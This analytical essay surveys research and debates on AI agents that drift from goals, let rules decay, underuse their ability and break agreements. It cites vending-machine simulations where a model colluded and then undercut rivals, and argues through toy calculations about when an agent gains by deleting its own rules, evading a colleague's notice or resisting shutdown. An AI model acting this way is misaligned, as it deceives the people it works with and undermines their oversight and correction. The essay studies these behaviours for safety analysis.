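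The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. Besides coding, they answered exam questions and questions about AI risk. Variance made up a larger share of the error on questions that took more reasoning. Such questions are also harder, so Hägele and colleagues compared longer and shorter attempts at each question. Variance still made up a larger share of the error in the longer attempts, although they were about as accurate as the shorter ones. Model size had a less consistent effect. For larger Qwen3 models, variance made up a smaller share of the error on easy questions but the same or a larger share on the hardest, where the trend was noisy.

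Hägele and colleagues also trained networks of several sizes to imitate an optimiser moving step by step towards the lowest point of a surface. Larger networks got closer, but their bias shrank faster than their variance. The researchers suggest that these networks learned the right objective before they could keep up a long sequence of steps towards it. If they are right, a system's behaviour can be hard to predict from its long-term goal even when that goal is stable.

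RobertM's LessWrong post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* criticises the paper using a hypothetical model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Almost all the model's error comes from variance, but it makes hardly any errors, and RobertM asks why that should reassure anyone that it won't pursue goals against their interests. Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, replied that this would be a much better position to be in. He added that he trusts measured relationships between kinds of error more than thought experiments as a guide to very capable systems. RobertM is right about the ratio, at least, because the share of error that comes from variance doesn't show how much error there is in total.

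*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the original paper's main experiment, which sorts questions by the amount of reasoning they take, isn't enough to establish its conclusion. Comparing attempts at the same question helps, but an attempt may be long because it had already gone wrong. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* says that the original paper's single score combines at least three kinds of failure, with different causes and remedies.

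The score ignores the order of events within a run, so a part-time modeller can't use it to tell whether an agent switched. If 30 copies of the assistant all plan until Wednesday and then all wait because of a promise, they vary very little, although every copy has switched. If each copy instead picks a goal at random at the start and pursues it perfectly, the copies vary a great deal without switching. High variance is still a reason not to treat any trigger as certain.

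### Running a vending machine

In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) followed agents through much longer runs. Each agent started with $500 and had to operate a simulated vending machine by ordering stock, setting prices and paying a $2 daily fee. A run lasted up to 2,000 messages and typically used about 25 million tokens. The agent could see only the last 30,000 tokens, but it could keep notes. Each model had five runs.

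| | Mean final worth | Worst run | Share of run before sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 82% |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 80% |
| One human, one run | $844 | $844 | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 44% |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 50% |

Even the best model had a run in which it sold nothing. Backlund and Petersson found no clear connection between when an agent broke down and when its context window filled up, so running out of memory is probably not the explanation. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, contrasts these erratic results with a smooth decline, but that contrast doesn't by itself show that something specific triggers a breakdown. If an agent had a constant 1% chance of derailing each day, about a third of its runs would derail within 40 days, at scattered times and without any trigger.

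False beliefs explain much of the shortest run of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though the failure looks like a change of goal. The agent believed that its orders had arrived when they hadn't, so it couldn't stock the machine. It also believed that ten days without sales would end the business, when in fact only ten days without paying the fee would. It announced that it was closing, and when the daily fee kept coming out of its account, it tried to contact the FBI. No one could have predicted this from the true state of the business alone, but someone who knew what the agent believed might have, because charges to a closed business look like theft.

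The idle spells of o3-mini are better candidates for near-term periods. At times the agent only moved on to the next day, without restocking or writing to suppliers, and its net worth fell. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by contrast, kept to one strategy throughout its best run. Nobody tested why o3-mini idled. Waiting may have become a habit, with each day's wait prompting the next, or the agent may have thought that a delivery was on its way. An experimenter could restart copies of the agent from an idle day, tell half of them that the machine is empty, and see whether those copies order stock. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also wrote a long summary every day and never read it again, though Backlund and Petersson suggest that writing it may have helped the model reason.

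Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a later version that lasts a full simulated year and adds difficulties such as hostile suppliers. Each model's score is still an average of only five runs, which is too few to rule out frequent breakdowns. A model that breaks down in 45% of its runs has a 5% chance of completing all five without a breakdown.

In a competitive version, three agents ran rival vending machines on the same street and could email one another. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. Another trade-press report, *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026), states that Opus 5 broke 11 agreements.

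A single plan explains why these emails might seem to show agents that cared about cooperation one week and profit the next. An agent gains by persuading its rivals to keep their prices high and then undercutting them. If Claude Opus 5 had a rule against breaking agreements, the rule was too weak to stop it on at least those 11 occasions. But a modeller can't assume that the same agent would break a promise to a colleague about a server, because a price-fixing agreement is a poor example of a promise worth keeping, and the agents may have suspected that the street wasn't real.

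### Ability that goes unused

An agent may also do less than it can. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, each 30 times per task, with three to five blocks. In one task, the agent had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks. The blocks were between 5 and 10 cm high, and each measurement had a typical error of 10%, so the agent had to measure each block several times to be reasonably sure which two were tallest. Averaging nine measurements of a 7.5 cm block, for example, reduces the typical error from 0.75 cm to 0.25 cm.

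Most models estimated heights fairly well when that was the whole task, but much worse when it was a step towards building a tower. They often took too few measurements. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full ability. Prompts meant to motivate the models helped only a little.

The same models could do better, so this isn't plain failure. It may be a near-term preference. If each further measurement is slightly unattractive to the agent, it will measure less once the reward is a few steps further away, as it would if it discounted later rewards. Or the agent may habitually start building once it has one number per block. The score covers the whole run, so it can't distinguish between these explanations, but comparing the measuring stage in the two settings shows where in the run the loss occurs. The paper also warns against reading too much into persistence.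 A language model can get stuck repeating the same output, so an agent that measures a block 40 times may be acting from habit rather than determination.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* looked at what distracts an agent in grid worlds. The agent coped well with intermediate goals and with changes to the grid that left the task equally difficult, but goal-like cues that were irrelevant to the task affected its behaviour. So a trigger may have to include things that a planner would ignore.

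### Changing the goal partway through

Studies of *goal drift*, in which an agent departs from the goal it was given, come closest to measuring a switch within a run. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, had agents manage a simulated investment fund, with one step for each quarter. Each agent had standing instructions either to maximise profits or to minimise emissions, and the stocks that served one goal did not serve the other. The drift score is the fall, compared with an undisturbed run, in the share of the budget that the agent puts into stocks that serve its assigned goal. If that share is 80% in the undisturbed run and 60% in the experiment, the score is 0.2.

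The experiments used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, with 20 random seeds for each condition. In one experiment, agents were told either to maximise profits or to minimise emissions. Over 30 quarters, they received news reports and emails that argued for the other goal but never told them to change. When the instructions only stated the goal, final drift scores were between 0.51 and 0.93 for agents told to maximise profits, and between 0.25 and 0.37 for those told to minimise emissions. Telling agents to ignore everything except their goal reduced drift significantly in every case.

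In another experiment, the agent had to pursue profits at first and return to minimising emissions once the fund reached a certain size. It had to check the fund's size itself. In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks after the change, even when the first phase had lasted 64 quarters. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a first phase of only 16 quarters. In general, agents were more likely to keep stocks they should have sold than to buy stocks they shouldn't have.

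This experiment resembles outcome devaluation. The agent should no longer pursue profit, and one that continues to do so is behaving as if from habit. To find the cue for this behaviour, Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with meaningless filler of the same length. Most agents then drifted much less, so distance from the instructions was not the main cause. When they instead replaced the agent's earlier responses with random strings, drift increased with the number of such responses in the context. They concluded that agents tend to copy the pattern of their own past behaviour, but called this evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant. An agent that copies random strings makes no trades, which the score counts as maximum drift, so this second test concerns copying in general rather than the adoption of a new goal.

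*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the work with newer models, including GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under pressure to change goals, these models showed almost no drift over 30 steps in ten runs each. But when they took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, several continued in the same direction, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal.

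When models took over after a change of goal, most invested new money correctly but didn't sell the unsuitable stocks they had inherited. A modeller can't classify such an agent as coherent or incoherent for the whole quarter, because only its new purchases fit the current goal.

In a further test, Menon and colleagues let each model pursue profits for 15 steps, then rewrote its standing instructions to call for low emissions. GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept to the old goal, while the version of Sonnet that reasons before acting usually switched. Models almost always followed one goal or the other completely. This is some of the best support for dividing runs at sharp boundaries, but the researchers deliberately made the two goals incompatible, which left little room for compromise.

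The results depend on the setting. Menon and colleagues also had agents order a queue of emergency patients, with the insured ahead of the uninsured, over five runs per model. Behaviour was more erratic in this task, but most models recovered better after taking over from GPT-4o mini. The researchers suspect that sorting a queue is easier than running a fund.

In both studies, the agents switched between two goals that they could serve directly in every quarter. An agent that follows the rule "buy low-emission stocks" makes the same purchases as one that plans to minimise emissions over the whole run. The drift score therefore shows which instruction governs an action, but not whether the agent is planning. An experimenter could test for planning by offering a stock whose emissions are high this year and very low from next year on, which a planner would buy and a rule-follower wouldn't.

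### Rules that fade

An agent can also stop following a rule that is still in force. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) describes a routine debugging session in which Mistral Large 3 had to include an incident number in every reply and avoid bullet points. At turn 13, it included the number in all its replies but used bullet points in 63% of them, though nobody had asked for them. Nemotron Super 120B and Qwen 3.5 397B also broke the prohibition more often as the context grew, while Gemma 4 31B never broke it.

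The paper attributes the decay to the growing distance between the agent and its instructions. That alone would affect both rules equally, so something else must explain the difference. The agent may be copying its earlier replies, in which an incident number is more conspicuous and so easier to imitate than the absence of bullet points. This would fit the findings of Arike and colleagues, but it needs a direct test.

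Other studies found similar losses. In *SEQUOR* (2026), which simulates long conversations using constraints taken from real conversations, models followed even a single constraint less accurately as the conversation went on, and the decline was much larger when several constraints accumulated. *Governance Decay* (2026) compared agents that had a rule in their full context with agents whose context had been summarised, across nine tasks and seven models, and reported that summarising can silently remove the rule. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) distinguishes remembering a constraint from being bound by it, and tests whether ordinary social pressure overrides constraints that a model still remembers. The modeller can make the same distinction by asking a copy of the assistant what it has promised, since an assistant that answers correctly but restarts the server anyway hasn't forgotten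 its promise.

The agent switched within the run, probably from one near-term influence, the rule, to another, its usual way of writing. It did not switch to a distant goal, since bullet points did nothing for the debugging. A modeller who treats every lapse from a rule as evidence of a hidden plan will infer plans that don't exist.

Fading also makes triggers less reliable. Suppose a part-time model assigns a probability of 0.95 to the agent keeping a rule whenever the rule applies. If the agent keeps it in only 37% of cases, as Mistral Large 3 did by turn 13, the model has an average log loss of about 2.75 bits per decision, compared with one bit for a coin toss. A model that predicts well in the first ten turns can thus do worse than random guessing later on. The assistant's promise not to restart the server is also a prohibition, so the modeller should check how well it predicts behaviour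 both early and late in a run.

### Stated preferences and actual choices

If a model had one stable set of preferences, a modeller could ask it about them and use the answers as the far goal. *Utility Engineering* (2025) asked language models which of two described outcomes they preferred, repeated this for many pairs, and tested whether one utility function fitted the answers. It reported that the fit improves as models become more capable, and took this as a sign of emerging value systems.

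Later work has confirmed that the answers are consistent. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities for seven models in four areas, such as countries and policies. The utilities predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices held back from the fitting, and at least 88.9% for every model in every area. Guessing would get half of them right. But the study's behavioural experiments found what its title calls a "utility-behavior gap", meaning that a model can rank outcomes very consistently without working harder for the ones it ranks higher.

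Whether actions follow a consistent ranking of their own is a separate question. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) had models choose between real tasks and again found more coherence in more capable models. It cites another 2026 study that found only moderate coherence in such choices. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an action. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) compares a model's answers to general questions with its answers to concrete scenarios, and treats the scenario answers as revealed preferences. *AI Revealed Preferences* argues that a comparison of this sort by Gu, Wang and Han did not test revealed preferences. That objection seems right for present purposes, because saying that one would leave a server running is different from actually leaving it running.

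These experiments collect separate choices and don't follow an agent through a long task, so they can't show switching within a run. They also don't show that a ranking governs an agent's behaviour for six weeks. A ranking obtained by asking the agent is a reasonable first guess at the far goal, but the modeller then has to test that guess against the agent's behaviour.

### Caring about more than the current instruction

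People also disagree about how much present models care about what happens beyond their current task. The LessWrong writer 1a3orn thinks that, with few exceptions, they try to complete the instruction in front of them and care extremely little about anything else. 1a3orn argues that if models liked completing tasks, they would look for more or try to persuade people to assign them some, and they don't. A commenter replied that instruction-following and confusion could not fully explain how o3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet behaved in controlled variations of tests, and that an explanation also needs preferences about what happens beyond the episode.

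Both claims could be true if some models have preferences that extend beyond the episode but these seldom affect their decisions. Models don't seek more work, which is good evidence against the long-term goal of completing as many tasks as possible but weak evidence against other long-term goals. The controlled tests, if sound, show that some models have preferences beyond the episode in some situations, but not that these preferences matter in ordinary work.

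"Episode" is also ambiguous. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes the *incentivized episode*, roughly the span of time over which training pushes a model to get results, from what people would normally call an episode, such as one conversation. If training rewarded an assistant for results over ten conversations, the assistant could care during the first conversation about the second without caring about anything beyond the incentivized episode.

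The modeller of the migration doesn't need preferences of this kind, since moving the records in six weeks' time is already a far goal within the current instruction. If 1a3orn is right, the modeller's job is easier, because the final state is the end of the task and nothing after it affects the value of an action. If the reply is right, values at the end of the task may depend on what comes later, and a model that ignores this is most likely to go wrong in the last few steps. An assistant that cared about its next assignment might spend its last day polishing a report that does nothing for the records.

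### How often agents switch, and on what cues

None of these studies reports how often agents move between far-goal and near-term periods. At most, a few put an upper limit on the rate of one kind of switch. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no wrong purchases after the change of goal in 240 runs, so if the runs were independent, the true rate is probably below about 1.2% per run. The runs shared 20 seeds, however, so the limit should be higher. For a newer model with no drift in ten runs, the corresponding limit is 26%. These figures apply to a simple choice between two clear goals, and either model might do worse in a company's computer system.

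There is more evidence about cues. Some models switch at once when an instruction changes. Others seem to continue the pattern of past actions in their context, whether their own or a predecessor's, even when it no longer serves the goal. Several models follow prohibitions less reliably as the context grows, and a summary can remove a rule altogether. A modeller should therefore treat the current instructions, the agent's recent actions, the length of the context and the time since the last summary as possible cues. The agent's beliefs should be included too, since the vending-machine runs show that a false belief can change behaviour a lot.

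In the promise example, anyone can check the project's state to see whether the rule applies, but copying and fading depend on the text in front of the agent. Two copies of the assistant could face the same server, deadline and promise but behave differently because one has a longer log. A state that records only the project would not include the log's length.

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) reports that there is no general criterion for goal drift or for keeping to a goal, and that telling drift from sensible adaptation remains an open problem. It also reports that agents can succeed at a task and still take a long time to adjust when their objective changes mid-conversation, a delay that a success rate would not show.

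None of the studies specified a trigger in advance, used it to predict when an agent would switch from planning to following a rule or habit, and checked the prediction on new runs. None gradually raised the stakes of a long project to find the point at which the agent would break a promise. None tested whether an agent, before making a promise, takes into account that it will keep it. An experimenter could do all three by running a few hundred copies of a single migration and varying the project's value, the help available and the length of the log.

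## Judge whether the division between periods will last

Suppose the trigger has passed its tests. On new runs, the assistant plans for the migration except when a promise blocks a useful step, and then it waits. The company wants to use the assistant for two more years, on longer projects and through several updates, and needs to know whether this description will still hold. It might not, because the assistant could get rid of rules that obstruct its goal, or training and competition could remove them.

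### What a planner gains by dropping a rule

If two utility functions take turns governing an agent, the agent may try to remove one while the other governs. In a 2025 exchange between Steve Byrnes and Jeremy Gillen, another participant pointed out that while the first function governs, the agent has a reason to change its code so that the first always governs. The promise example fits if only the project counts on Monday. With the rule in place, the assistant plans around it by declining the colleague's help, and gets 8. If it could delete the rule, it would promise, restart the server anyway and get 9. Deleting the rule is therefore worth 1 to the project, or 4 if the promise is already outstanding.

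If the assistant already counts the penalty on Monday for any promise it breaks later, the incentive disappears, because breaking the promise looks worse to it than declining the help. Whether the incentive exists therefore depends largely on exactly what the rule covers.

| The rule is about | Delete the rule, then restart the server | Have another program restart the server |
|---|---|---|
| What the assistant does right now | Allowed | Allowed |
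| What the assistant does at any time | Ruled out | Allowed |
| Whether the server stays up as promised | Ruled out | Ruled out |

Gillen made a similar distinction. He argued that an AI with a preference against personally committing murder won't necessarily build a successor that shares it, whereas an AI that wants more people to live will build one that wants this too. He compared the first preference to disgust at picking up insects. Someone who feels this disgust may be happy for another person to pick them up, and might want to lose it if it got in the way often enough.

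Byrnes replied that some preferences about oneself seem to extend to successors. If you build a robot that murders your friend, you were a bad friend even though you didn't do the killing yourself. He wasn't sure that this notion of responsibility would hold up under close philosophical study. Gillen agreed that such preferences could be quite stable, but thought that the versions with fewer loopholes looked more like goals about consequences. The last row of the table supports Gillen's view, because an assistant that cares whether the server stays up, whoever acts, also has a reason to stop its colleagues from restarting it. The modeller should then treat the rule as a goal about states along the way.

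### Limited contexts and limited options

In their dialogue *Context-dependent consequentialism*, Gillen and mattmacdermott discuss how long such limits last. Gillen claims that high capability implies long-term goals that are stable across contexts, and that context-dependent goals are unstable once the agent reflects on them. In the dialogue, mattmacdermott uses "context-dependent" in two senses, which anyone who models an AI system as an agent only part of the time should distinguish.

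A goal may be active only in some contexts. For example, a system could search ahead when it plays chess but repeat jokes it has heard without considering their effect. Alternatively, a goal may explain only some of the choices an agent makes at one time. The goal of an AI carrying out a six-month research project might explain why it ran one experiment rather than another, but not why it ran either of them instead of hacking into a server to get more GPUs for its experiments.

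A modeller can separate contexts by date, but the research AI plans and fails to consider hacking during the same period, so the modeller has to limit the list of actions instead. Similarly, the assistant might choose expertly among twenty ways of copying tables and never think of restarting the server. Its log would look as if it had a rule against restarts, but it might restart the server as soon as somebody mentioned the option.

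Gillen first treats the research AI as a planner with constraints, as if it had blacklisted every plan for gaining GPUs. He grants that such a system can exist and be stable, because the constraints are as much a part of its goals as the outcome is. This concession matters because it means reflection need not weaken a rule that the agent really holds. But Gillen thinks getting the right constraints into an AI is about as hard as getting the right goal into it.

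But mattmacdermott has in mind a system that has learned, perhaps from human examples, to combine useful habits of thought that don't include looking for other people's GPUs. Gillen replies that research constantly requires noticing that one lacks something, working out where to find it and getting it, so a system that has learned to do this in thousands of settings should also do it when it lacks computing power. He claims that any truly novel six-month project has more than ten parts that differ more from the training data than the search for GPUs does, though he has no exact measure of difference.

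His interlocutor objects that what a system can recall may depend on how it stores its knowledge. Some language models can name Tom Cruise's mother but, given her name, can't name her son. Gillen answers that a system could still use the general procedure of looking for what it needs, even if some facts were hard to retrieve. He seems right about obstacles that resemble everyday ones. It would be odd if an assistant that looks for faster tools every day never thought of a restart. But this shows only that the assistant will think of the option, and a rule can still stop it from taking it.

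Gillen and mattmacdermott also consider an AI researcher rewarded during training for ideas in the style of the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. mattmacdermott expects this training to change which ideas the AI considers without giving it a new goal. Gillen agrees that things other than goals influence behaviour, but expects planning to override them often. For example, after six months of reading other people's research, the AI might notice that it rarely has certain kinds of ideas and practise having them. If training had changed its goal instead, it might keep the style even after learning that this hindered its other goals. The two published the dialogue unfinished, with no reply to this last point.

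If Gillen is right, habits the agent notices are likely to disappear before its rules do. If each weekly review has a 5% chance of revealing that the assistant's rechecks waste time, the habit has about a 36% chance of surviving twenty reviews. The modeller can speed this up by asking a copy of the assistant to read its old logs and propose improvements.

Even if the division lasts, the system can still be dangerous. In another discussion, about an imaginary AI that wants as many granite spheres as possible, a commenter lists agents that differ from a textbook maximiser but would be dangerous for the same reasons. One tries to maximise spheres during only one second in five, and spends the other four trying not to be turned off. A modeller could correctly report that it maximises spheres 20% of the time, but what it does the rest of the time protects its ability to keep doing so. Another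 agent never sends a command whose hash (a numerical fingerprint) starts with 123. If the hash is in hexadecimal, this blocks about one command in 4,096, and the agent can usually get round the restriction by adding a space to the command.

### An agent that values its rules

In *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, Byrnes argues that an agent can plan for the distant future and also care about other things for their own sake. He sketches an AI that scores each plan on how well it fits two ideas, "there will ultimately be lots of paperclips" and "the humans will remain in control", and then combines the scores, perhaps as a weighted average. The word "remain" is essential because an AI that cared only that people ended up in control could take power now and hand it back much later.

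Byrnes then asks what would stop this AI from modifying itself to drop the second idea. He answers that the AI would have to plan the modification, and the plan would score very badly on keeping people in control. Suppose an ordinary plan scores 0.6 for paperclips and 1 for control, while a plan that begins with such a modification scores 0.9 for paperclips and 0 for control. With equal weights, the ordinary plan averages 0.8 and the other 0.45. The AI would prefer the second plan only if paperclips carried more than about 77% of the weight. It therefore preserves its own restraint only if control carries enough weight, just as a penalty of 10 protects a promise only up to a certain stake.

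Byrnes admits that this doesn't cover an AI that changes itself by accident or without thinking. He also leaves open what happens when the AI meets situations where "in control" no longer has a clear meaning. Critics in the comments find the proposal too abstract, and one asks Byrnes to write down a utility function for "the humans remain in control" in a toy environment, so that others can try to break it. The request is reasonable, because the answer depends on how the AI trades one score against the other. But the sketch is enough to refute the claim that a capable planner must want to remove any preference that isn't about the distant future.

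### Rules that earn cooperation

An agent may also keep a rule because other agents reward it for doing so. In the 2024 thread, faul_sname argued that agents that predictably pursue their long-term goals no matter what will find it harder to get others to cooperate. They therefore have a reason to hold rules that others can see. In the version of the promise example where the colleague can read the assistant's plans, the help is worth 5, and the assistant gets 9 by keeping its promise and 8 by doing without help. Openly deleting the rule would lose the colleague's help and leave the project worse off by 1.

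This argument depends on how well others can see. Suppose the colleague has a probability $d$ of noticing beforehand that the assistant has deleted its rule. If the colleague notices, there is no help and the project is worth 8. If not, the assistant takes the help and restarts the server, for a total of 13. Deleting the rule has an expected worth of

$$8d+13(1-d)=13-5d,$$

which is more than 9 whenever $d$ is below 80%. Even a fairly observant colleague would not be enough.

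Repeated dealings give the assistant a reason to keep its promises. Suppose the same choice arises every week, and the colleague can discover a broken promise only afterwards. Breaking a promise gains the assistant 4 that week. If the colleague finds out and never helps again, the assistant loses 1 in each remaining week. With a 50% chance of discovery, the assistant gains on average by breaking the promise only when fewer than eight weeks remain, and breaks even when exactly eight remain. Cooperation also protects rules less well once a system needs little from others, or once they can no longer punish it.

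If the assistant follows a rule only as long as doing so attracts help, the rule is part of a longer plan. The modeller could then drop the near-term periods and use a single planner that values its reputation. If the assistant also keeps its promises in the last week, when nobody will deal with it again, it probably values the rule itself.

### Whether a rational agent must keep its goals

The arguments so far assume that an agent protects what it cares about. This assumption is part of the *instrumental convergence thesis*, which holds that agents with very different final goals will pursue many of the same intermediate goals, because those help achieve almost any final goal. Proponents usually include gaining resources and preserving one's goals among them, but Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that goal preservation should not be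 included.

A critic illustrates the argument of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* with a simplified version of one of the paper's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose this goal before the second. She starts painting but doesn't press the button, so she loses the goal and never finishes the wall. According to the paper, she never fails to take the means to a goal she has at the time, because she stops painting only after she has lost the goal.

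The critic replies that Marian is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because at that moment she still wants a blue wall, and keeping the goal is a necessary means to getting one. Southan and his co-authors had considered this objection. They accept that it would normally be irrational for Marian to deprive herself of the means she needs, for example by throwing away her paint. But they make an exception when the means is the goal itself, because she can never fail at a goal she has already abandoned. The critic's reply seems stronger, at least if having a goal includes wanting the result.

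Another commenter shows what is at stake by writing down two kinds of agent. If $V_t$ is what the agent values at time $t$, and $t_0$ is the present, they maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_t V_{t_0}(s_t)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}\sum_t V_t(s_t).$$

The agent on the left judges the whole future by its present values, while the one on the right judges each moment by the values it will have then. For example, the assistant might be able to replace its goal of moving the records, worth 8, with the goal of leaving the server alone, worth 10 by the new goal's standard. The agent on the left sees that the records would not get moved, scores the replacement at 0 and refuses. The agent on the right scores it at 10 and accepts, because it prefers whichever goals are easiest to satisfy.

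Southan says in the discussion that keeping a goal usually does make an agent more likely to achieve it, and that the paper does not predict that agents will abandon their goals. The paper claims only that abandoning a goal does not in itself make an agent irrational. Rationality alone may therefore not guarantee that a planner will defend its far goal, or that an honest agent will defend its honesty. To predict whether the assistant will defend either, the modeller has to find out which values it uses to judge its future. The modeller could start by offering it a change of goal and seeing whether it refuses.

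### Pressure from makers and competitors

An agent that never thinks about its own rules can still lose them if developers and markets favour agents without them. Grace lists three ways coherence arguments could affect real systems: an agent may reform its own inconsistent preferences, its makers may reform them, or coherent agents may do better in competition.

She thinks Shah's objection doesn't remove this pressure, because the pressure depends on what goes on inside the agent. In her illustration, two couples sit in parked cars. One couple are enjoying each other's company, while the other can't agree whether to drive to the mountains or the sea. An observer sees two stationary cars, but the second car will probably move once the couple in it agree.

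Her other example is an assistant that agrees to a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, then saves $1 by switching to one that is valid only in the evenings. It now pays $6 and can't attend the classes. Some utility function fits these choices, but if the assistant actually wants a good membership and to save money, it has a reason to change. Grace expects such changes to make agents more goal-directed on average, because inconsistency wastes effort, as it does when a company keeps replacing its chief executive with someone who has different plans.

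An AI may have no reason of its own to end a division between periods. Grace considers a creature that values a red ball at fifteen blue balls on Tuesdays and at ten on other days. It isn't inconsistent, since it may care what day it is, so it has no obvious reason to change, but its owner may have one. If you would refuse to pay $13 for a red ball and your AI buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday, the two of you together could have done better. Similarly, the company that pays for the delays may want to change an assistant that plans on Mondays and follows rules on Wednesdays, even if the assistant has no reason to change itself.

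But the makers' pressure doesn't always favour the far goal. A company would gladly train away useless rechecks, but it may want an assistant that keeps its promises to staff and customers. Grace herself says nobody knows how strong these forces are. They evidently haven't made humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years, and they may not apply to a system that has nothing like preferences.

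### What the exploitation arguments leave open

Some people would go further and say that any agent that isn't an expected-utility maximiser can be led into choices that are worse by its own standards. *There are no coherence theorems*, by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, denies that any theorem shows this. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, for example, doesn't show that an agent that violates its axioms will lose anything.

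Thornley's main target is *completeness*, the axiom that an agent either prefers one of any two options or is indifferent between them. Suppose someone has no preference between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them choose the egg. If they still have no preference after the dollar is added, they have what Thornley calls a preferential gap. Such a person might trade the egg for the album, and then the album for the egg minus a dollar. They had no preference between the options in either trade, but they end up with something worse than they had at the start.

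Thornley answers that they can follow a policy of never choosing an option worse than one they previously turned down. After trading the egg for the album, they refuse to trade the album for the egg minus a dollar. This never requires them to act against a preference, provided they know which trades are coming, can plan ahead and don't have circular preferences. A critic responded with a theorem showing that an agent can't have circular preferences if nobody can pump money out of it. Thornley accepted the theorem but pointed out that an agent can avoid circular preferences without being an expected-utility maximiser.

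If Thornley is right, the assistant doesn't need a fixed rate for trading promises against deadlines to avoid being exploited. It could be coherent about the project and still have a gap in its preferences between the project and its promises. But the policy requires the assistant to remember what it turned down. If a summary of its context leaves that out, the assistant loses the protection.

*Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) examines the same argument as a way of predicting how advanced AI will behave. The argument's two main premises are that an agent which violates any of the four axioms can be offered trades that lead to a certain loss, and that advanced AI will avoid such losses. Bales rejects the first premise because nobody has an argument that it holds for continuity, the axiom that absolute rules violate.

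The closest argument concerns an agent that will not accept any risk of some bad outcome, however small. It will pay a penny to avoid a risk of 10%, 1%, 0.1% or less. Each penny does buy it a lower risk, so it has no certain loss. Bales calls this quasi-exploitation and doubts that advanced AI would necessarily avoid it. On completeness, he leans towards disagreeing with Thornley. He suspects the exploitation argument succeeds when the aim is to model how an AI behaves, rather than to find out how it actually makes decisions, though he doesn't develop the point.

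Competition can remove an absolute rule that nobody has exploited, if following the rule is expensive enough. Suppose the assistant takes 1,000 actions a day, each with a one-in-a-million risk of crashing the server, and pays a penny each time to avoid the risk. It spends £10 a day to avoid a crash that would happen about once in 1,000 days, or £10,000 for each crash avoided. If a crash does only £500 of damage, a company would save money by switching to a rival system with a weighted rule.

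### Do minds or tasks need to be coherent?

1a3orn doubts that making AI systems more capable will make them more coherent. People who want to become more capable try to earn money, make powerful friends or take courses, while those who want to become more coherent go on long walks to think about what they have really wanted, or try very different things to see what they like. Becoming capable mostly requires knowledge of the world, while becoming coherent requires knowing and changing oneself, and a mind with limited computing power has to choose between them. 1a3orn adds that people and language models both learn to act long before they can reflect on themselves, so they start out as tangles of habits that even they don't understand.

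Thane Ruthenis replied that "Coherency isn't demanded by minds, it's demanded by tasks." A complicated task may take many actions in different fields over a long time, and a system can complete it only if all those actions serve the task. The longer and more varied the task, the more the system must resemble an agent whose goal is that task. 1a3orn basically agreed, having already suggested that a whole process might be coherent even if the model inside it isn't.

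Ruthenis expects the parts of a mind that have long-term goals to bring the short-sighted parts under control, because only the long-term parts plan ahead. 1a3orn disagrees, and thinks that data and surroundings usually shape a mind more than its existing goals do. Other parts might resist the long-term ones, and in some social settings people distrust anyone who has long-term goals without firm short-term rules.

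Their point of agreement supports a part-time model. If tasks require coherence, the assistant must be coherent about the migration while it works on it, but not about everything else. Far-goal periods should then grow longer as developers train systems on longer tasks. Training pushes against rules only when they obstruct the task. Suppose keeping promises lowers the chance of success by 50 percentage points in one training task out of a thousand. The average reduction across all tasks is 0.05 points. A habit that lowers the chance of success by 2 points in every task has forty times the effect, so training that rewards only success pushes much harder against that habit than against keeping promises.

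Other participants pointed out that "coherent" covers several abilities. One, who trains models to deny knowing certain facts, expected that it would remain fairly easy to get those facts out of smarter models. A system may need to stick to a goal for months and resist attempts to distract it, but most useful work doesn't require it to hide a secret from someone who controls all its inputs. So even if its tasks put strong pressure on a system to be coherent in some ways, it might remain inconsistent in others.

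### Accepting shutdown and correction

An AI is *corrigible*, in the narrow sense used in *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, if it doesn't resist when people shut it down or change its goals. It doesn't disable its off switch, and it repairs the switch if it breaks. It also doesn't press the switch itself or persuade anyone else to. Whether the assistant stays corrigible depends on why it accepts shutdown now.

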